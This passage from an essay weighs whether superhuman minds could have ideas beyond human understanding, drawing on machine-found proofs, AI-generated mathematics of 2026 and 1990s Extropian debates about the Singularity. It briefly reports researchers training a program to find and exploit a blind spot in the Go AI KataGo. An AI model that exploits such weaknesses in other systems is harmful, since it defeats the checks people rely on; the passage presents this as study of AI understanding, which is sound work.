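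KataGo makes mistakes too. In 2022 researchers trained a second program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, which revealed that KataGo often misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, studied how to exploit this and came to understand something about Go that a much stronger program had missed. In 2023, without a computer's help, he used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

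### Proofs that nobody reads

In mathematics, a machine can supply a complete proof, which is more than a good move in a game. People can then see whether having the proof is enough to understand the result.

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must have different colors. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it at the University of Illinois in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that there can't be a smallest map that needs five colors. Such a map couldn't contain a country with only three neighbors, for example, because you could shrink that country to nothing, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back in a color its neighbors hadn't used. Appel and Haken compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and proved that the smallest map needing five colors would have to contain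 at least one of them. A computer spent about 1,200 hours confirming that it couldn't contain any of them.

Mathematicians understand the plan of the proof of the four color theorem, and anyone can understand the case of a region with three neighbors, but no one has found a single reason that covers all the cases. A later team cut the list of cases to 633 in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked every step. His version made people more certain that the theorem was true, but it didn't give them a shorter reason.

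The best-known extreme is a proof about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². Suppose you paint every whole number from 1 upward red or blue and try to avoid any triple whose numbers are all the same color. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that you can get as far as 7,824 but never to 7,825.

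The first half is easy to confirm, because a computer can check a successful coloring in a second. The second half requires ruling out every possible coloring of 7,825 numbers, and the count of those colorings has 2,356 digits. The researchers divided the problem into a million smaller ones, each of which fixed the colors of some of the numbers. The program then worked out which other colors those choices forced. If 3 and 4 are red, for instance, 5 has to be blue. When the forced colors contradicted each other, the program could discard a huge number of colorings at once. The work took about two days on 800 processors. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, or about 200 million books of the size used earlier for Egan's notebook, which would take more than half a million years to read at one a day.

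Heule and colleagues described proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information", with no direct understanding involved. A person can still understand the last step. Once you fix the color of one number, every successful coloring up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and 625 and 7,800 blue. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so making 7,825 either red or blue would complete a triple of a single color. That explains why the coloring stops there, but showing why those four numbers must have those colors takes the rest of the proof, which is as long as 200 million books.

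Later the same year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) described a second check of a reconstructed version of the proof, using a checking program that had itself been mathematically proved correct. This made an error less likely but gave no new insight into why the theorem is true.

Heule and colleagues asked whether a proof that humans can read exists, or whether nothing better than the enormous division into cases is possible. If a short proof exists, a Power might find it even if people never do. If none exists, a Power could work through the cases faster than humans can, but it would have no deeper reason to grasp. So a proof that no human can read isn't, on its own, an example of something that another mind understands and humans can't.

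### The mathematics of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, machines began to produce long proofs that contained ideas. On 8 September OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but that they had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting.

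They had reason to believe it because OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Lean gives people a reason to accept a theorem without explaining it, much as Merlin's answers did for Arthur. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. When Lean subtracts one counting number from another, for example, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who forgets this may write down a different claim from the one in the paper, and Lean will still accept a valid proof of that claim.

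A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thought the code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two proofs. A mathematician could therefore work through all 166 pages of the paper believing that a computer had checked the argument, when it had not.

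The same day, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with its ChatGPT Pro service. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27 percent. About 156 of the 372 (42 percent) came with a complete proof in Lean, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already repaired fourteen manuscripts and withdrawn three. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the withdrawals were due to a sign error, found on 7 October, that invalidated one argument and affected two related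 papers.

The repairs are a modest success for human readers, since Leech and colleagues note that such corrections are normal at the frontier of mathematics. Explaining the results has gone more slowly. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's solution to one of his favorite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". This is one reader's opinion of one paper, but the leading mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October included many critics of the AI companies, and Hindustan Times describes the companies' recent papers as almost impenetrable to human minds.

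By then OpenAI had announced further results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, has a sound mathematical basis. The proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it, so outsiders could not check it or try to understand it.

Mathematicians can also understand a proof before they can fully check it. The American mathematician Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculation. Hales understood his strategy because he had designed it. But The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that the journal's referees couldn't certify the whole proof after years of work. He then turned to having a computer check it. Mathematicians had the reasons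 for Hales's result before they were certain of it, whereas they are still waiting for the reasons behind much of the work from 2026, even though they have some certainty that it is correct.

### How long people would have to try

Understanding a hard proof can take much longer than a few weeks, even when a human wrote it. The Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems, in three papers in 2002 and 2003, totaling about seventy pages. Experts took until 2006 to publish full accounts of the argument, all much longer than the originals, but nobody took the delay as a sign that Perelman's thinking was beyond human comprehension.

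The manuscripts of 2026 are also hard to read for reasons unrelated to the limits of human brains. Some are badly written, and there are hundreds of them. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that bad writing used to be a sign of a bad mathematician, and that AI has made this sign unreliable. Readers now have less evidence for deciding which papers deserve months of their time. Better writing would help, and people edited the text of one OpenAI result, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it more readable. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company will also pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

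Navier–Stokes is an especially weak example of an alien thought, because human mathematicians were getting close to solving it. Fields Medalist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next million-dollar problem to be solved. Two mathematicians who had been working on it, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas. ACS says the company denies this. Models like OpenAI's also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it would be surprising if their concepts were entirely foreign. AlphaZero is a better test because it had no human games to learn from, though it still played a game that humans invented.

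All this evidence supports practical incomprehensibility. Machines already produce results that experts can't understand in the time available, and in 2026 they produced hundreds of them. The gap has also shrunk in some places where people worked at it. Go professionals improved within a few years, and Nunn turned part of an endgame table into advice. Absolute incomprehensibility is much harder to test, because a success shows only that one particular idea was within human reach, and a failure may only mean that nobody has yet tried for long enough or found the right explanation.

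After half a century, the four-color theorem still depends on a long list of cases. That could be because humans can't grasp the simple reason for it or because there isn't one. It would help to see what else a machine could do with its supposed understanding. Heule and colleagues conjectured that the painting of numbers must also fail at some point with three colors, with four, and so on, but nobody knows where. Suppose a machine quickly calculated the stopping points for three, four and five colors, and long searches later proved it right each time. We could reasonably think it had understood something about the problem that 200 terabytes of cases don't show. Mathematicians could then ask it to teach them, and if they still didn't understand after decades of good teaching, Yudkowsky's side would have its first serious evidence.

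## Whether the belief is more than faith

Nobody had evidence of that kind in December 1996, and several Extropians thought belief in the Singularity was turning into worship. Calling it worship was a serious insult on this list. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), a declaration Max More wrote as president of the Extropy Institute, based the movement's values on human well-being "rather than on an external religious authority".

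### The charge of worship

Yudkowsky had made one of the remarks behind the complaint. In a discussion of the cost of reviving people from cryonic storage, he wrote that this would happen after the Singularity, when costs would be effectively zero. On 2 December Eric Watt Forste quoted a protest by Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member, against the "singularity-worship" on the list. Sandberg said that many members saw the Singularity as easy and inevitable, although it had no more real support than the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat. If there was better support, he wanted to see a well-researched paper. Forste agreed, pretended to confuse the Singularity with the Rapture, and pointed out that members couldn't agree on what the Singularity was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Two hours later James Rogers called the Singularity an excuse for doing nothing.

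The two sharpest lines in the thread are harder to attribute. One is "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity", and its writer added that people could still create a wonderful future through critical thinking and hard work. The other is a warning that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky quoted both without naming anyone, but he addressed part of his answer to "my good Lyle and More", apparently meaning Max More and a member called Lyle. Eight months later, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) credited the warning to Sandberg with the qualifier "I believe". Sandberg joined that discussion and didn't correct him.

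The layout of Yudkowsky's original answer suggests that Sandberg didn't write the disputed lines. Email programs put a ">" in front of each quoted line and add another when someone quotes the line again. A sentence that is certainly Sandberg's has two of these marks, so Yudkowsky copied it from somebody else's reply. Both disputed lines have only one, so they probably came from More or Lyle, though the marks don't show who wrote which.

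The complaint that the belief makes people passive has no bearing on whether it is true, just as a forecast of rain can keep people at home and still be correct. The evidence for passivity was also mixed. Peter McCluskey, another member, found the Singularity one of the most powerful motivators possible, because a sudden transition made it easier to imagine one person making the difference between a friendly future and a hostile one. Sandberg guessed that 95 percent of people would react in the opposite way, because so much responsibility would frighten them. When McCluskey admitted that the idea made him more complacent about cryonics research, Leitl replied that the harm was already done.

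In 1997 Yudkowsky told the list that the critics had been right about passivity. He had thought it absurd that anyone would read about the Singularity and then sit back, but a professor who worked on more efficient chickens had read *Staring* and wondered whether to retire, because he thought everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky persuaded him that well-fed people would help bring the Singularity about.

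### What Yudkowsky had experienced

His first defense against the charge of worship was that he, unlike his critics, knew from experience what it was like to deal with a smarter mind. Some of this experience came from changes in his own abilities. While taking the antidepressant Prozac, which he said switched off his creativity, he spent days writing a program to simulate Life, and it kept crashing. After he stopped taking the drug, he removed the bugs, simplified the program and doubled its speed in about fifteen minutes. He asked readers to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

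If "days" meant three working days of eight hours, Yudkowsky was nearly a hundred times faster the second time. That comparison overstates his improvement, because he started the second time with his earlier draft. More importantly, it only covers how quickly he could improve a program. He didn't say that he couldn't have understood the improvements while on Prozac if somebody had shown them to him, and Sullivan never denied that smarter minds would be better at inventing things.

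Yudkowsky's other experience was reading Hofstadter. He was sure he would never match Hofstadter, and years later he was still finding gems in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that he had missed. He concluded that the work of an ordinary mortal who is smarter than you is "almost impossible to comprehend". But a reader who finds more in a book each year is understanding it better, as Sullivan would have predicted. A better example would have been a chapter that still made no sense after many readings and a patient explanation from Hofstadter.

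The appeal to experience also made him hard to argue with. He told the other members that they had never faced anything smarter than themselves, which he had no way of knowing, and that all their objections came from "your merely human mind", though his own arguments came from a human mind too. He did admit that he might be as wrong as they were.

In the same post, Yudkowsky warned that if he said someone was wrong, they almost certainly were. After another member called him arrogant, he defended the warning by citing Sturgeon's Law, a joke by the science fiction writer Theodore Sturgeon that 90 percent of everything is crap. If so, any idea has a 90 percent chance of being wrong before anyone examines it. But the same odds apply to Yudkowsky's ideas, so a critic who told him he was wrong would also be right nine times out of ten. He added that a single flaw destroys a chain of reasoning,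 which is true, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason.

### Two accusations of faith

The next evening, after Sullivan had warned that the curve of intelligence might level off, Yudkowsky gave the list his definition of smartness and described the Perceptual Transcend, his model of a mind that takes in all human knowledge at a glance. He conceded that his earlier statements had sounded like faith.

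He also admitted to "an unjustified but probable faith that the Powers can do better". He was referring only to the Perceptual Transcend, an idea that took him thirty seconds, and it requires very little faith to expect a vastly smarter mind to improve on that.

He then made the same accusation against his opponents. He asked what basis they had for their "unmodeled, unbacked claim" that there would be no Singularity, and said it looked to him like pure faith. Sullivan answered six days later that he had already described one event he would call a Singularity, and that he was challenging only the "super-strong" version. The accusation therefore applied to whoever had written that there would be no Singularity at all, but not to Sullivan.

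Sullivan's remark about the curve didn't need much faith either, because he said only that it could level off. That is enough to show that Yudkowsky's extrapolation was uncertain. It takes much more to show that the curve does level off, and at the human level. Sullivan believed that it does, but he never claimed to have established it.

The most religious part of Yudkowsky's post concerned ethics. He argued that people usually pursue one goal for the sake of another, as when someone crosses the room to get a tissue to stop an itch. If you keep asking for reasons, you eventually reach goals that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. Yudkowsky thought that a Power would question those too, and would look for a goal that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life. This goal would be the same for every observer, so a Power that found it would be ethical and would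 not kill everyone. He said that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

Sullivan replied, "I care," and asked how Yudkowsky could know that the Meaning of Life would make a Power ethical when he didn't know what that meaning was. Another gap in the argument is that the chain of reasons may end in goals that nothing justifies. Yudkowsky said his belief in the meaning of human lives wasn't all faith, but the rest of his reasons were unpublished.

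Later that month a member called Hara Ra observed that replacing "Powers" with "God" turns the thread into theology. The substitution works well on some sentences, but it hides a difference in the reasons behind them. Yudkowsky derived his conclusion from a theory of how goals work, and Sullivan could attack that theory.

In *SI*, Yudkowsky (1996) made fun of a clergyman who had described Heaven as a city with diamond buildings, twelve gates and room for a hundred billion souls. He used the comparison to criticize another member's picture of an artificial intelligence with an IQ of 1,600 that finds people annoying. He thought both had taken a familiar thing and made it bigger. But religious thinkers had made this complaint long before him. In the twelfth century, the Jewish philosopher Maimonides held that people can say only what God is not, because every positive description makes God too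 much like the things they know.

### Testing both claims

A belief can sound religious and still have good reasons behind it. It is fairer to judge it by whether its holders state their premises, how they respond to objections, and whether anything could show them to be wrong.

Both sides support their premises reasonably well, except the ones their arguments most depend on. Yudkowsky left open whether a mind could have wholly new kinds of thought, Sullivan never argued that carrying out a thought leads to understanding it, and Deutsch couldn't show that human explanations have no limit.

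Their responses to objections improved over time. In his first post, Yudkowsky said it was pointless to discuss anything in a world with transhumans. Sandberg later complained that people often ended discussions this way, just as believers do by invoking the will of God. A day later Yudkowsky had replaced this position with a model that others could criticize, and by 2002 he claimed only that nobody could know beforehand that the Singularity would be understandable. Sullivan also weakened his claim when he settled for events that people could explain afterward. But he too could always end a discussion, either by answering a failure to understand with a request for more time or by classifying the person who failed as damaged.

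It is much harder to say what would show either side to be wrong. The universality claim is that for every idea a Power can grasp, there is some amount of time in which a human could grasp it. No observation can settle this claim or its exact denial, the incomprehensibility claim, because people who fail to grasp an idea for a century may still succeed in the next, and a success shows only that humans can grasp that one idea. In the 1950s the British philosopher John Watkins called statements of this form "all-and-some" statements. His main example was the principle that every event has a cause. Scientists who can't find a cause may have missed it, but the principle still gives them a reason to keep looking.

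Evidence can still make one claim more likely. Suppose somebody thinks that one in ten of a Power's ideas is beyond humans. The Power picks twenty of its ideas at random, and people eventually learn all twenty. If one in ten were out of reach, the chance of this would be only about 12 percent. Someone who began equally confident in the one-in-ten view and in universality should now give the one-in-ten view a probability of about 11 percent.

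But if only one idea in a million is out of reach, twenty successes are almost certain under either view, so they give us almost no reason to prefer one. A believer in incomprehensible ideas can always claim that they make up a smaller share, which makes the belief harder to disprove but also less interesting. The ideas tested should also be a random sample. The concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero weren't, because the researchers had thrown out those that another version of the program couldn't learn.

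Failures could also be informative, if people kept track of how long each idea took. Suppose they learned fifteen of the twenty ideas in about a month each and had made no progress on the other five after a century. If ideas differ only in how long they take, we would expect a few to take a year, and others ten years or fifty. Universalists would have to say that five ideas take at least 1,200 times as long as the rest, with nothing in between. This wouldn't refute universalism, but it should make universalists less confident.

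### The missing example

People who believe that some ideas are beyond human understanding can't explain one to a human audience without showing that humans can understand it. From outside, this makes the belief look suspiciously like a religious mystery. But we should expect to have no examples if the belief is true, and also if universality is true, so their absence isn't evidence for or against the belief.

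Logic offers something close to an example. Suppose Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, and no human ever finds this out. Then this sentence is true: "The number was even, and no human ever knows that it was." A Power could know this if it had some way of reconstructing Caesar's head. No human could, because a human who knew the whole sentence would know that the number was even, which would make the second half false. The American logician Frederic Fitch published the general argument in 1963. Alonzo Church, of the Church–Turing thesis, had suggested it to him in 1945 as an anonymous referee.

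So there can be truths that a Power could know and no human ever could. But Yudkowsky couldn't have used this example, because it is about knowing rather than understanding, and humans can understand the sentence.

Mathematics also shows that people can sometimes be sure examples exist without being able to prove that any particular case is one. Nearly every row of two million 1s and 0s can be printed only by a program at least a million digits long, because there are far fewer shorter programs than rows. If you made a row by flipping a coin two million times, you could be practically certain that it needed a program that long. But in the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that nobody can prove this about any particular row, as long as our methods of proof never lead to false conclusions. If such a proof existed, a program could search through all possible proofs until it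 found one, then print the row that the proof was about. The search program might be only ten thousand digits long, so the row wouldn't need a million-digit program after all, and the proof would be wrong.

That certainty comes from counting the programs, and nobody has found a similar way to count ideas. If a brain has only finitely many possible states and there are infinitely many ideas, then one brain can't hold all of them. But a person might still be able to learn any one of them after forgetting some others, and a Power of finite size would have the same limit.

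Without a proof, believers could look for indirect evidence. Suppose rival companies build two machines with very different designs. One machine finds an idea and teaches it to the other in an hour, and the second machine can then solve new problems it couldn't solve before. People receive the same lessons, rewritten in every way anyone can think of, and make no progress for decades. The second machine's success would show that the idea was real and teachable. Nobody can say that about a chess table or a proof with 200 terabytes of cases. A universalist could still argue that the lessons suited machines better than people.

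A person with an enhanced brain could help answer that. She might be able to say what she had been missing and try to teach it to someone with the abilities she used to have. If she succeeded, the enhancement would only have saved her time. If she and everyone like her failed, they would be in the position Yudkowsky claimed for himself in 1996, except that other people could test what they said.

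### Deutsch and the supernatural

Deutsch gave another argument for comparing belief in things humans could never explain to belief in the supernatural. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he imagined human understanding as a bubble with an inexplicable world outside it. He argued that what happens inside the bubble would depend on what was outside, so people could keep their explanations only by avoiding certain questions. They would have no way to tell whether Zeus ruled the world outside.

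This is too much to ask of an explanation. Isaac Newton explained the tides by the pull of the Moon and the Sun, and his account was very good even though he admitted that he didn't know what caused gravity.

Deutsch's charge does apply when someone explains every strange event by saying that a Power did it for reasons beyond human comprehension. That answer would fit any event, so it explains none, and it is as easy to vary as the story of Persephone. The claim that a Power may have thoughts we can't grasp is different, as long as nobody uses those thoughts to explain anything.

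### The Singularity as a religion

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) makes the most formal version of the charge. It describes three views of how to justify beliefs about things that are both momentous and unseen, such as the existence of God. Rationalists require a proof or at least a strong argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists hold that people ought to believe without evidence or even against it. The paper classes the belief that a Singularity will occur within about a century as fideistic. It argues that the arguments for the belief fail and that direct observation counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language.

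That observation has become less convincing. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist John Horgan still accuses believers of worshipping technology because they are too smart to worship God, but he admits that ChatGPT surprised him.

An argument in a longer version of the paper supposes that human minds can do more than any Turing machine, for instance by completing infinitely many steps and then carrying on. If so, a machine limited to ordinary computation could never equal a human. This is logically possible, so human-level artificial intelligence isn't certain. But hardly anything outside mathematics is certain, and the writer Michael Anissimov replied that there was no good reason to believe human minds have such powers.

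Vinge replied that pure rationalism has little use outside mathematics, and that scientists combine reasoning with experiments. When they can't yet do the experiments, as with most distant technology, they can prepare several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, because without it there would be fewer failed inventions but also fewer successful ones.

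The paper also uses the word "fideist" too loosely. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, an online discussion about the religious origins of such ideas, a commenter pointed out that the researchers set out to debunk arguments for the Singularity while calling its believers fideists. People who offer bad arguments aren't fideists, because they agree that a belief needs reasons. By that standard, Yudkowsky wasn't a fideist, though his reasons could be weak. In the 1998 discussion with Finney and colleagues, he wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen because he personally thought he could bring it about, given enough computing power and help on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

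Even a successful argument against a Singularity within a century wouldn't settle the dispute with Sullivan. Powers might arrive in a thousand years and still have thoughts no human could grasp, or arrive next year and be perfectly understandable. The universality claim is also at least as momentous and unseen as the Singularity. Nobody has proved it, and nobody could directly perceive a human understanding everything. Anyone who holds the Singularity to such a strict standard has to hold Sullivan to it as well.

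Scholars of religion have been more interested in where the ideas came from. Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation. He called the two men's outlook Apocalyptic AI and argued, as Geraci and Robinson summarize it, that they borrowed the structure of those texts. The ancient writers expected God to replace a corrupt world with a perfect one and give the faithful new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to take over the universe and people to escape death by moving their minds into computers. The anthropologist Beth Singler found that communities that aim to perfect human reasoning and look down on religion still return to religious stories and images.

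These comparisons mostly concern promises of immortality, but 4 Ezra also contains an argument much like one of Yudkowsky's. Ezra wants to know why God lets the wicked prosper, and an angel tells him to weigh fire, measure the wind and call back yesterday. When Ezra says that he can't, the angel asks how someone who doesn't understand the things he grew up with could hope to understand the ways of God. Yudkowsky likewise began with a human author he couldn't fully understand and concluded that Powers would be far beyond him. (Two of the angel's examples haven't lasted, since scientists now measure wind speed and can weigh the gases in a flame.)

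Universality has religious roots too. In 1599 the German astronomer Johannes Kepler wrote in a letter that the human mind could grasp the laws of nature, because God had created people in his own image so that they could share his thoughts. If resembling religion counted against a belief, it would count against both sides.

The resemblance does matter if people still rely on the religious idea to justify the belief. Kepler had a good reason to think that human minds matched the universe, if his theology was right. Someone who keeps the conclusion but gives up the theology needs another reason, which is why Sullivan turned to Turing machines and Deutsch to the jump to universality. Similarly, a commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross* argued that the movement's roots in Russian religious thought are relevant only if its members still share some mistaken belief with the earlier thinkers. Otherwise,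 as another commenter said, the argument is guilt by association.

Whether a group behaves like a religion has even less to do with whether its beliefs are true. In *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, one contributor joked that if the Singularity is a religion, it is the only one with a plausible mechanism of action. Another objected that a religion is also a set of practices, such as rituals, charismatic leaders and attempts to convert people, but a group could have all of these and still be right about what machines will do.

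If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, its appeal is a reason to doubt it. Yudkowsky made this point about himself and his friends in 1998 in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to Vinge, a mathematician, as something that refers to itself and so can't be known, and to Hanson, an economist, as rapid but predictable growth. To Yudkowsky, who "loved intelligence", it appears as the power of intelligence to tear down the foundations of the world. Each trusts his own field above the others, and they are still debating at the end. Two days later Mitchell Porter, another member of the group, announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin. He said the result confirmed that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans.
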